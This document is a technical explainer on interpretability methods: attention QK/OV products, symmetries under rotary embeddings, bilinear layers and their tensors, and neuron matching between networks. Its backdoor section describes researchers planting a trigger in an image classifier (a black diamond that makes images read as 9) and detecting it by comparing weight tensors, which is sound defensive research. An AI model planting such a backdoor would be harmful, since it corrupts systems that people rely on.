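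Products also show how heads in different layers work together. In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If "Harry" appears again after "Harry Potter", such a head raises the score of "Potter" as the next token. To make this possible, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Potter" also records that "Harry" came before it. The induction head's key at that position uses this record, so it matches the query from the second "Harry". To find such pairs of heads, the researchers multiplied the later head's QK matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix and compared the size of the result with the sizes of the two factors. Only one head in the first layer had a substantial connection of this kind to heads in the second.

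These models are unusually simple. In a standard transformer, MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters, and many attention heads use the outputs of MLPs. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected to understand less than a third of a standard transformer's parameters this way.

### Order parameters for an attention layer

As with the committee machine, a few overlaps between weight vectors can show what an attention layer has learned. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, trained a student attention layer to imitate a teacher. Each input is a sentence of two tokens, and each token is a vector of d random numbers. The teacher mixes the two vectors in proportions that depend partly on their content, through a fixed weight vector Q*, and partly on their positions. A parameter ω, between 0 and 1, sets the share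 that depends on position.

The student has one head. A single trainable vector Q supplies both its query and its key weights, and it uses the token vectors themselves as values. It also adds a fixed position vector p to the first token and subtracts it from the second. Up to scaling factors, two overlaps tell the possible solutions apart:

θ = Q · Q* and m = Q · p

Cui and colleagues found two main solutions. In the positional solution, θ is zero and m is nonzero, so the student's attention depends partly on the tokens' positions, and the student has learned nothing about the teacher's content rule. In the semantic solution, m is zero and θ is nonzero, so attention depends on the tokens' content.

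Which solution has the lower training loss depends on α, the number of training sentences divided by d. For a wide range of ω, the best solution switches abruptly from positional to semantic at a critical value of α. This value rises with ω because the content rule is harder to detect when it contributes less to the answer. In simulations with d = 1,000 and ω = 0.3, the measured overlaps agreed well with the theory.

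Attention helps the student only once it has learned the content rule. In the same setting, Cui and colleagues compared the student with a simpler model that mixes the tokens in fixed proportions. The simpler model made smaller errors when the positional solution was best, and the student made smaller errors only at or above the critical amount of data.

The student has only one head and its QK matrix is QQᵀ, so the overlaps do not have the ordering problem that complicated the committee machine. Only the sign of Q remains free. Reversing it reverses the signs of θ and m, but θ² and m² depend only on the QK matrix.

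The theory describes the best solutions, but not how training finds them. Cui and colleagues had to start gradient descent at p to reach the positional solution reliably, and at Q* to reach the semantic one. From a random start, it could end in either one or get stuck elsewhere. Computing θ also requires a known teacher, but m has a direct equivalent in models like GPT-2, because the position vectors are among the model's weights. Multiplying a head's QK matrix by them on both sides shows how much its scores depend on position alone.

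### Rotary embeddings and query-key normalisation

Many recent language models, including Llama, use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which put something between the query and key weights after all. RoPE groups the d_head coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score then depends on the distance τ between the two positions:

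xᵀ W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K y

where R(τ) applies the rotations for that distance.

Most choices of M no longer cancel. For example, in a single pair of coordinates, the query (1, 0) and key (0, 1) have inner product 0. At a distance where R(τ) is a quarter turn, the key becomes (−1, 0) and the score is −1. If M doubles the first coordinate of the query and halves the first coordinate of the key, the score at distance zero is still 0, but the score at the quarter turn changes to −2.

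*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives which changes still leave the attention scores the same under RoPE. Preserving the score at distance zero requires the key weights to change by (M⁻¹)ᵀ, as before, and preserving the scores at other distances requires this matrix to commute with every R(τ). Only matrices that rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately do so. That leaves two free numbers per pair, or d_head in total, instead of d_head². Tran and colleagues (2026) proved that these changes, the free choice of N and the reordering of heads are the only symmetries of a layer with RoPE, under conditions similar to those of the earlier theorem.

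Many of these models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. All the heads in a group must use the same change of coordinates. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), a layer with both features has G × d_head undetermined numbers in its query and key weights, where G is the number of groups, instead of d_head² per head. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads in 8 groups and a d_head of 128, so the count falls from 524,288 to 1,024. The number of head orderings also falls, from 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ to 8! × (4!)⁸ ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁵, because heads that share keys must stay together.

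RoPE makes the weights more nearly unique, but one QK matrix no longer describes a head. A rotation by an angle φ equals cos φ times the identity plus sin φ times a quarter turn, so each pair of coordinates contributes two products to the score. One multiplies the pair's query and key weights directly, and the other puts a quarter turn between them. A Llama head has 64 pairs, so it needs 128 matrices of rank at most 2 instead of one matrix of rank 128. Computing them still requires only multiplication. The pairs also have a natural order, because each rotates at its own speed.

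Some models, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, also use query-key normalisation, which divides each query and key by its length (up to a constant) and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. M can then no longer stretch the internal coordinates freely, because that would change the lengths. Without RoPE, three products would determine the scores: the QK matrix with the learned numbers included, W_QᵀW_Q for the lengths of the queries, and W_KᵀW_K for the lengths of the keys. With RoPE, the matrices for the separate pairs replace the QK matrix. Neither RoPE nor query-key normalisation affects the OV matrix.

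### The basis of the residual stream

The rows and columns of the QK and OV matrices correspond to coordinates of the residual stream, which have a fixed meaning only within one model. Elhage and colleagues note that the stream has no privileged basis, which means we can rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Even swapping the two stream coordinates of the toy head changes its QK matrix from ((3, 1), (6, 2)) to ((2, 6), (1, 3)).

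The normalisation steps determine which changes of basis are possible. RMSNorm divides a stream vector by the root mean square of its entries, which a rotation does not change. Theus and colleagues use this to show that rotating the stream is an exact symmetry of transformers with RMSNorm, if the learned scales are multiplied into the neighbouring matrices. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, but they show how to rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm by changing the neighbouring weights.

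Two models trained from different random starts therefore have no common basis for the residual stream, so comparing their QK matrices entry by entry is as meaningless as comparing their neurons by index. Adam may break the symmetry between directions, because it adapts the step size for each coordinate separately, but the order of the coordinates is still arbitrary. The problem affects attention and MLPs equally, since rotating the residual stream changes the incoming and outgoing weights of every hidden neuron.

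Token embeddings provide a common frame for models with the same vocabulary. If an orthogonal matrix O changes the basis of the stream, W_E becomes OW_E and the QK matrix K becomes OKOᵀ, so

(OW_E)ᵀ (OKOᵀ) (OW_E) = W_Eᵀ K W_E

The token tables described above are therefore comparable across models once the heads are in the same order. We can also describe a hidden neuron by how strongly it responds to each token's embedding and how much it changes each next token's score. This description does not depend on the basis of the residual stream, but the order of the neurons is still arbitrary.

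The frame works best near the network's input and output. The first attention layer reads the embeddings almost directly, but later layers also read the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, which the token tables leave out.

### What neuron order does not explain

Elhage and colleagues made little progress with MLPs. They wrote that the clearest way forward would require individually interpretable neurons and that they had found few. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features of the text. Neuron order cannot explain the lack of progress, because Elhage and colleagues studied one model at a time. Listing polysemantic neurons in a standard order would not separate the features.

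Attention weights can mislead too, even after we multiply them out. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* replaces the MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters with 4,096 more interpretable features, then calculates every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. There are about 331 million of these connections, and they all pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so some are large without serving any purpose.

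A large invariant number can still be irrelevant to what the model does. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the model's predictions raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, but a connection's size poorly predicted its effect. The connections that pass through QK matrices showed the same pattern.

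### Do separately trained models learn the same heads?

The uniqueness theorem applies to layers that compute exactly the same function, which layers in two separately trained models practically never do. A head in one model may have no close counterpart in the other. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how often counterparts exist. They trained 26 kinds of GPT-like model, which differed in depth, number of heads, optimiser and whether they had MLPs. From different random starts, they trained 50 copies of each kind with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each of two twelve-layer versions of GPT-2 small.

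The researchers compared the heads' attention patterns instead of their weights. An attention pattern is the table of softmax results for one text, with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it reads from. The head's internal coordinates and the stream basis don't affect this table. For each head in one copy, they calculated the cosine similarity between its patterns and those of every head in the same layer of another copy, averaged over 100 prompts. They kept only the best match, so the score doesn't depend on head order, and averaged it over all the other copies.

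In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models, and in models with eight or twelve layers the least stable layer was usually near the middle. Letting a head match one in any layer of the other copy raised the scores slightly but didn't change the pattern.

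Even unrelated heads have some similarity, because attention patterns contain no negative numbers and the first position can attend only to itself, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads have counterparts. If two heads each attend to a single token at every position, and never to the same token after the first position, their similarity is still 1/L on a prompt of L tokens, which is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for fifty. This may partly explain the reported drop in stability on longer prompts. Several heads can also have the same best match, which could make a layer look more stable than a one-to-one matching would.

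Training with AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay, made heads clearly more stable in the eight- and twelve-layer models and in all models without MLPs, while prediction quality hardly changed. Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. However, the size of W_Q is not a sound observable, since doubling W_Q and halving W_K changes it without changing the head. The correlation may still be informative if training keeps query and key weights at similar scales, but the size of the QK matrix would be a better test.

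Across separately trained models, the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues compared the streams with a similarity measure that rotations do not affect, so each model's arbitrary basis did not matter. They compared heads by the cosine similarity of their attention patterns, which has a different baseline, so the size of the difference in stability is hard to interpret. It is still plausible that separately trained models form similar representations in the stream but divide the computation differently among their heads.

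## Bilinear layers, whose weights combine into one tensor

We can multiply an attention head's weight matrices together because no nonlinear function acts on its internal coordinates one at a time. An MLP gains the same advantage if we replace its nonlinear function with a multiplication. The result is a bilinear layer:

f(x) = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

Here L and R are two matrices of incoming weights, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and D holds the outgoing weights. This is a SwiGLU layer without the SiLU. Hidden neuron h has two lists of incoming weights, l_h and r_h, and its value is (l_h · x)(r_h · x).

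*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested bilinear layers in transformers and traced the idea to a 2007 language model. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed them as a way to make MLPs easier to understand.

### From neurons to a tensor

Multiplying out one neuron's value gives a sum over pairs of inputs, with l_hj r_hk as the coefficient of x_j x_k. Adding up the neurons gives output i as

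fᵢ(x) = Σ_jk A_ijk x_j x_k, where A_ijk = Σ_h D_ih L_hj R_hk

A is a third-order tensor, a table of numbers with three indices. The entry A_ijk is the weight on the product of inputs j and k in output i. The neuron index h appears only inside the sum, so reordering the neurons leaves A unchanged. Rescaling a neuron's l_h, r_h and outgoing weights by factors that multiply to 1 also leaves A unchanged.

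One ambiguity remains. Since x_j x_k = x_k x_j, the function depends only on A_ijk + A_ikj, not on how the total divides between the two entries. Symmetrising the tensor, which means replacing both entries with their average S_ijk, removes this freedom. The function then determines every entry. If e_j is the input with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere,

S_ijk = ½ [fᵢ(e_j + e_k) − fᵢ(e_j) − fᵢ(e_k)]

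Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal. Unlike the uniqueness theorems for tanh, ReLU and attention layers, this result needs no conditions on the weights. It holds even if the layers have duplicate neurons, dead neurons or different widths.

One example is a layer with two inputs, one output and two neurons. The first neuron has l = (1, 2) and r = (1, 0), the second has l = r = (0, 1), and both outgoing weights are 1.

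| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₁² + 2x₁x₂ | x₂² | (x₁ + x₂)² |
| Contribution to A | ((1, 0), (2, 0)) | ((0, 0), (0, 1)) | ((1, 0), (2, 1)) |
| After symmetrising | ((1, 1), (1, 0)) | ((0, 0), (0, 1)) | ((1, 1), (1, 1)) |

Swapping the neurons, or doubling one list and halving the other, gives the same A. Exchanging l and r in the first neuron changes A to ((1, 2), (0, 1)) but leaves the symmetrised tensor the same. A single neuron with l = r = (1, 1) has the same symmetrised tensor, so it could replace both neurons.

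We can put the example network's weights into a bilinear layer by using its incoming rows for both L and R. Each neuron then squares its input, and the layer computes x₁² + x₂² − (x₁ + x₂)² = −2x₁x₂. Its tensor is ((0, −1), (−1, 0)), which describes the whole function, although the same table only partly described the ReLU version.

Without biases, a bilinear layer gives the same output for x and −x. Adding a constant input of 1 supplies the missing linear and constant terms, and each output's matrix in the tensor gains one row and one column. A single layer's tensor is feasible to build at moderate size. With 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the tensor has about 227 million distinct entries, compared with 4.7 million weights in a layer of 2,048 neurons.

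### Reading the tensor through eigenvectors

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, analysed the tensor one output direction at a time. Choosing a direction u, such as the score for the digit 5, and adding up the matrices Sᵢ with weights uᵢ gives one symmetric matrix Q. Every symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of length 1 with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, so the output in direction u is

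xᵀQx = Σₘ λₘ (vₘ · x)²

This rewrites the layer as a new set of neurons that each square their input. These neurons have a natural order, by the size of their eigenvalues, and do not depend on how the computation was split among the original neurons. In the two-neuron case, Q has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the eigenvector for 2 is (1, 1)/√2.

Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on images of handwritten digits and clothing. For each class, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, at slightly different positions. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on model size, whereas the weights of separately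 trained networks show almost no similarity when compared neuron by neuron.

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to construct, without running the model, patterns that made the classifier misread images when added to them. These patterns lowered accuracy more than shuffled versions did. In a classifier trained without added noise, the eigenvectors also revealed overfitting, because they gave weight to pixels near the edge of the image that are almost never active.

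They also tried a puzzle with a known answer, in which a classifier labels a digit "true" if it resembles a particular image of a 1 or that image's negative. Their bilinear classifier for this task had one large eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector showed the target image. Earlier researchers had needed the training data and a hint to solve the puzzle, but they were working on the original network, which isn't bilinear, so they could not have used the eigenvector method.

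### Language models

In a classifier with one hidden layer, the classes provide the output directions. The middle layers of a language model have no such obvious directions, so Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks trained to represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

A six-layer model trained on children's stories has a feature that responds to words such as "not" and "never" and raises the probability of positive words such as "good". Its largest interactions multiply a negation feature by a feature that predicts negative words. Neither has much effect alone, because the two main eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, and the rest are much smaller.

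The bilinear version of the example network works the same way. Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and its output is ½(x₁ − x₂)² − ½(x₁ + x₂)². If either input is zero, the two terms cancel and the output is zero.

An approximation that used only the two large eigenvalues correlated at 0.66 with the negation feature's actual activity. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also tested many features in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough to reach a correlation above 0.75, measured only on inputs where the feature was active.

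This result depends heavily on the autoencoder. When Pearce and colleagues trained one 16 times longer, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error barely changed. Autoencoders also learn from a dataset, so the language-model analysis does not rely on weights alone. Eigenvectors must be perpendicular to each other, so when a layer uses many features, the eigenvectors may not line up with those features.

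### Tensor similarity

The tensor also gives a way to compare two networks. The tensor similarity of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues is a cosine similarity between functions:

similarity = ⟨f, g⟩ / √(⟨f, f⟩⟨g, g⟩)

where ⟨f, g⟩ is the average of f(x) · g(x) over inputs whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. No sampling is necessary. The average of x_j x_k x_l x_m equals the number of ways to split the four indices into two pairs of equal indices. For two bilinear layers without biases and with symmetrised tensors S and T, this gives

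⟨f, g⟩ = Σᵢ [2 Σ_jk S_ijk T_ijk + (Σ_j S_ijj)(Σ_j T_ijj)]

For f = (x₁ + x₂)² and g = −2x₁x₂, the formula gives ⟨f, f⟩ = 12, ⟨g, g⟩ = 4 and ⟨f, g⟩ = −4, so their similarity is −4/√48 ≈ −0.58.

The similarity is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. This is because two vectors have a cosine of 1 only if they point in the same direction (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and functions and symmetrised tensors correspond one to one. Without symmetrising, two layers that compute the same function can have a similarity below 1. For example, a single neuron with l = (1, 0), r = (0, 1) and outgoing weight −2 also computes −2x₁x₂, but the cosine between its unsymmetrised tensor and that of the three-neuron version is 0.71.

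### Several layers

Each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial that the network computes, so three layers give degree 8. With 256 inputs, the full tensor would have 256⁸ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries for each output. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid building it by working through the layers in order:

1. Start with a table G that compares the two networks' inputs. Both networks have the same inputs, so G is the identity matrix.
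2. For each neuron (l, r) in one network and each neuron (l′, r′) in the other, compute (lᵀGl′)(rᵀGr′) + (lᵀGr′)(rᵀGl′). The two terms cover both ways of pairing the incoming lists.
3. Multiply the resulting table by the two networks' outgoing weights. This gives a new G, which compares the two layers' outputs.
4. Repeat for every layer, then add up the diagonal of the last G.

The combined tensor doesn't depend on the order of the hidden neurons or the basis of the intermediate layers. This matters for transformers, because the tensor of a single middle layer still depends on the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream.

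These steps symmetrise each layer separately, since symmetrising the full tensor would require building it. As a result, equal functions can have a similarity below 1 in deep networks, although a similarity of 1 still guarantees that the functions are equal up to a positive factor. For example, one network can compute x₁x₂ in its first layer and square it in the second, while another computes x₁² and x₂² first and then multiplies them. Both compute x₁²x₂², but the first G is zero, so the procedure gives a similarity of 0, whereas an exact average over normal inputs would give 1.

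### Detecting a backdoor

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on a one-layer classifier of house numbers from SVHN, a dataset of street photographs. After normal training, they added a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labelled those images as 9. The classifier learned this backdoor, and 96% of attacks with the diamond succeeded. Its accuracy on clean test images was 81%.

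They then compared saved checkpoints from before and after the backdoor. The table shows the average similarity between checkpoints from the same period minus the average similarity between checkpoints from different periods, so a higher number means a clearer separation between the two periods.

| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of raw weights | 0.15 |
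| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, class 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Outputs on images with the diamond gave the clearest separation, but using them requires knowing the trigger in advance. Tensor similarity needed no images, and restricting it to one class at a time pointed to the class under attack. It requires a clean checkpoint for comparison, though, and doesn't show what the trigger looks like. Some of the separation may also come from ordinary further training.

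All these checkpoints came from one training run, so their neurons were already in the same order. To compare separate runs, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a second classifier from a different random start, first on the digits 0 to 8 and then on all ten. They subtracted the earlier tensor from the later one to get a difference that represents learning the digit 9. The first classifier's similarity to this difference fell when its training continued without 9s and recovered when the 9s returned.

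Normally distributed inputs look nothing like photographs, so tensor similarity could emphasise differences that never matter in practice. In a toy task with four input numbers, it had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of outputs for eight of nine input distributions. The correlation fell to 0.61 when the last input was always −10, because many of the weights then had no effect on the output.

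The language-model experiment used a two-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed distinct periods of training with sharp transitions, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The model had attention layers but no MLPs, so the experiment shows that the method works on text models but doesn't test whether it handles hidden neurons in them.

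### What bilinear layers cost

None of this applies exactly to networks with standard nonlinear functions. One can stack a SwiGLU layer's three weight matrices into a single table, but *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that the table does not act on the input as one operation. The survey also notes that gated layers with a nonlinear function remain the default in deployed language models. Comparing whole transformers this way also requires replacing softmax.

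The case for bilinear models therefore depends on how well they perform. Besides the language-model tests by Shazeer and by Pearce and colleagues, two papers report comparisons on small models. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) reports training stacks of bilinear layers on SVHN, and *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) compares several kinds of gated layer.

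| Source | Task | Bilinear | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer | Filling in missing text, loss | 1.648 | SwiGLU 1.636, ReLU 1.677 |
| Pearce and colleagues | Children's stories, loss | 1.337 | SwiGLU 1.321 |
| Abohwo and Mosen | Children's stories, loss | 1.907 | SwiGLU 1.904 |
| Abohwo and Mosen | Clothing images, accuracy | 84.6% | SwiGLU 86.8% |
| Dooms and colleagues | SVHN with four layers, accuracy | 86.5% | ReLU 88.0% |

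Bilinear layers beat plain ReLU layers in Shazeer's test and came close to SwiGLU on text, but they did worse on images. Dooms and colleagues claim equal accuracy in their abstract, but their bilinear stacks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points behind at every depth. Pearce and colleagues tested models with about 30 million parameters, and SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training data. The gap almost vanished when they compared the models at equal training time instead of equal data.

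The largest models trained from scratch in these comparisons have about 500 million parameters. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, found that bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about equally well at that size. A model that also replaced softmax attention needed about 4% more batches of data to reach the same loss. Smaller versions did much worse, possibly because Riggs used settings that others had tuned for a small softmax model. His estimate for the attention variant ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. "Comparable performance" is a reasonable description of bilinear MLPs in language models of up to about 500 million parameters, but these experiments do not show whether it holds for models hundreds of times larger.

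Researchers can also convert an existing model to bilinear layers. SiLU is the function z · sigmoid(βz) with β = 1. At β = 0 the function becomes z/2, which makes a SwiGLU layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to zero in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, while training it on 400 million more tokens. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept SiLU, and the gap was still shrinking. Each MLP in the converted model has an exact tensor, but that tensor describes the new weights, and the original model may have computed its answers differently.

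## Matching the neurons of two networks

Most deployed language models do not use bilinear layers, so comparing the MLP weights of two such models usually involves first putting their neurons in a common order. Neuron matching means searching for the reordering of one network's neurons that best fits the other's.

Let v₁, …, vₙ be the neuron vectors of one layer and u₁, …, uₙ those of another. The order-free distance between the layers is the smallest distance that any reordering σ can give:

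d = min over σ of √(Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − u_σ(i)‖²)

It is zero exactly when the two layers lie in the same orbit. Expanding the squares gives

Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − u_σ(i)‖² = Σᵢ ‖vᵢ‖² + Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖² − 2 Σᵢ vᵢ · u_σ(i)

Only the last sum depends on σ, so the reordering with the smallest distance is the one with the largest total inner product.

### Solving one hidden layer exactly

The table gives the inner product of every neuron in the example network with every neuron in its reordered copy.

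| Original | Copy 1: (0, 1, 1) | Copy 2: (1, 1, −1) | Copy 3: (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2: (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3: (1, 1, −1) | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A reordering selects one entry from each row and each column. Leaving the copy's neurons in their given order selects the diagonal, which sums to 1. The best reordering selects entries that sum to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so the squared distance is 7 + 7 − 14 = 0.

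Choosing entries this way is a linear assignment problem. Taking the largest entry first can miss the best total. In the table ((5, 4), (4, 0)), it gives 5 + 0 = 5, while the other choice gives 4 + 4 = 8. Exact algorithms assign a number to each row and each column so that every entry is at most its row number plus its column number. The sum of these numbers is an upper limit on the total of any assignment, so an assignment that reaches the limit must be the best. In the earlier three-by-three example, the row numbers 2, 2 and 3 and the column numbers 0, 0 and 0 give a limit of 7, which proves that no ordering has a total above 7.

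The algorithm adds one pair at a time and adjusts the numbers as it goes. Each pair takes about n² steps, so all n pairs take about n³. For an MLP layer in GPT-2 small, this is about 2.9 × 10¹⁰ steps. A modern computer can do this easily, even though the layer's neurons have about 10^9,381 possible orderings.

The order-free distance removes only the effect of reordering. The second form of the example network, with neuron vectors (−1, 0, 1), (0, −1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), computes the same function as the original, but the best assignment between the two has a score of only 1, so their order-free distance is √12 ≈ 3.46. Differences in scale also affect the distance, so for ReLU networks one should normalise each neuron before matching.

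### Why depth makes matching hard

With two hidden layers, the total inner product of networks A and B is

⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₃ᴬ, W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries of two matrices and adds up the results. The middle term contains both permutations. To judge whether two second-layer neurons have similar incoming weights, we need to know which first-layer neurons those weights come from, and the best matching of the first layer depends in turn on the second.

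*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) proved that this problem is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The paper also proved that, if they are right, no algorithm this fast can guarantee a score within a fixed factor of the best one. Both results concern the worst case, so they don't show how hard the problem is for networks that people train in practice.

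Their weight-matching algorithm avoids the difficulty by changing one layer at a time:

1. Start with the neurons of both networks in the order given.
2. Pick a hidden layer k and keep the order of all the others fixed.
3. For each pair of neurons, one from each network, add the inner product of their incoming weights to the inner product of their outgoing weights. The resulting table is Wₖᴬ Pₖ₋₁ (Wₖᴮ)ᵀ + (Wₖ₊₁ᴬ)ᵀ Pₖ₊₁ Wₖ₊₁ᴮ.
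4. Solve the linear assignment problem for this table and reorder layer k of network B to match.
5. Do the same for the other hidden layers, in random order, and repeat until a full pass changes nothing.

No step lowers the total, and there are finitely many orderings, so the loop eventually stops. It can stop at an ordering that could be improved only by reordering the neurons in two layers at once.

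The loop took three seconds for networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, and about three minutes for a very wide image classifier. In a few tests, it exactly undid a random shuffle in three or four passes. This is much easier than matching separately trained networks, because a perfect match exists.

### Why one pass is not enough

Some earlier methods go through the layers once and match each layer by its incoming weights alone. Ainsworth and colleagues give an example where this fails. The two networks below each have two hidden layers of two neurons, and they compute almost the same function for positive x.

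| | First layer | Second layer | Output weights | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, 1.01 | ((1, 0), (0, 0.01)) | 1, 0 | x |
| Network B | 1, 1.01 | ((0, 0), (0, 1)) | 0, 1 | 1.01x |

Network A uses the first neuron in each layer, and network B uses the second. Their first layers have identical incoming weights, so a single matching pass leaves every neuron in place. Averaging the weights then gives a network that computes about 0.5x.

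The loop may also leave the first layer unchanged at first. It then swaps the neurons in the second layer, because the output weights match better that way. When it returns to the first layer, it swaps the neurons there too, because their outgoing weights now match better when swapped. The averaged network then computes 1.005x.

Repeated passes also matter for real networks. Ainsworth and colleagues matched two large image classifiers and averaged them. The averaged network classified 51% of images correctly when they ran the full loop, but only about 7% when they stopped after one pass.

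### Why transformer MLPs separate

The residual stream separates a transformer's MLPs, so if both models use the same basis for the stream, matching the neurons of each MLP is a separate linear assignment problem, which we can solve exactly. For GPT-2 small, this means computing twelve 3,072 × 3,072 tables of inner products, one per MLP.

Matching neurons by the inner products of their weight vectors works for a base model and its fine-tunes. Separately trained models have different residual stream bases, so these inner products are meaningful only after we align the bases. The choice of a common basis affects every layer, so we can no longer match each MLP separately. Alternatively, we can match neurons by a quantity that does not depend on the basis, such as their activations on the same text.

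### Matching neurons by their values

Activation matching runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs the neurons whose values are most alike. If the rows of Zᴬ and Zᴮ list each neuron's values on all the inputs, the best reordering is the permutation matrix P that maximises the total inner product ⟨Zᴬ, PZᴮ⟩. This is again a linear assignment problem, and each layer of a deep network can be matched independently. Using correlations instead of inner products keeps the rescaling of ReLU neurons from affecting the matching. Ainsworth and colleagues found that the two versions worked equally well.

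The result depends on the inputs. On (1, −1) and (1, 1), the second neuron of the example network has the values 0 and 1 and the third has 0 and 2, so they are perfectly correlated and correlation-based matching cannot distinguish them. Adding the input (−1, 1), where their values are 1 and 0, separates them. A neuron that is zero on every input cannot be matched this way, because its correlation with any other neuron is undefined.

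Activation matching also ignores outgoing weights. The network ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has the same incoming rows as the example network, so each neuron has an exact match even though the two networks compute different functions. Weight matching would detect the difference because it also compares outgoing weights. In Ainsworth and colleagues' image experiments, the two methods performed similarly, but weight matching was orders of magnitude faster and needed no data.

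### Soft matching by optimal transport

A one-to-one matching requires layers of equal width, and it handles duplicates badly. If one network has the neuron (1, 0, 1) and another splits it into (1, 0, 0.3) and (1, 0, 0.7), the original should correspond to both. Sidak Pal Singh and Martin Jaggi allow this in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* (2019). Optimal transport finds the way to move material from one set of places to another that minimizes the total distance traveled, weighted by the amount moved. Here the places are neurons, and the distance between two neurons depends on how different they are. The result is a table showing what share of each neuron is matched to each neuron in the other network, instead of a permutation.

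With equal widths and equal shares, there is always an optimal plan that is a permutation. *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (2023) describes adding a penalty that softens the plan, with a parameter that controls how far each neuron's share spreads. The standard method for computing these softer plans is Sinkhorn's algorithm. It raises e to the power of each entry in the table of inner products, then repeatedly divides every row by its sum and every column by its sum until all the sums are 1. For the example network and its copy, this gives the three correct pairs shares of 0.68, 0.68 and 0.87. Multiplying the inner products by 4 beforehand brings the plan closer to a permutation, raising those shares to 0.98, 0.98 and more than 0.999.

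Unlike a permutation, soft matching generally changes the function the network computes, because applying a table of shares to the weights mixes neurons before the nonlinear function acts on them. For example, an equal mixture of a neuron that reads x₁ and one that reads x₂ reads their average, and no later layer can recover the two values from it. According to the survey *Deep Model Merging* (2024), Singh and Jaggi's method also makes only one pass over the layers. This saves time but leaves the method open to the failure described above.

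### Relaxed and learned matching

Sinkhorn's algorithm is useful for permutations too, because its output changes smoothly with its input. One can therefore use gradient descent to search for soft permutations of all the layers at once, then turn them into real permutations at the end. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) uses a method of this kind by Peña and colleagues, because it can change several layers together where the layer-by-layer loop would get stuck. The problem is NP-hard and the method is approximate, so it may still miss the best ordering.

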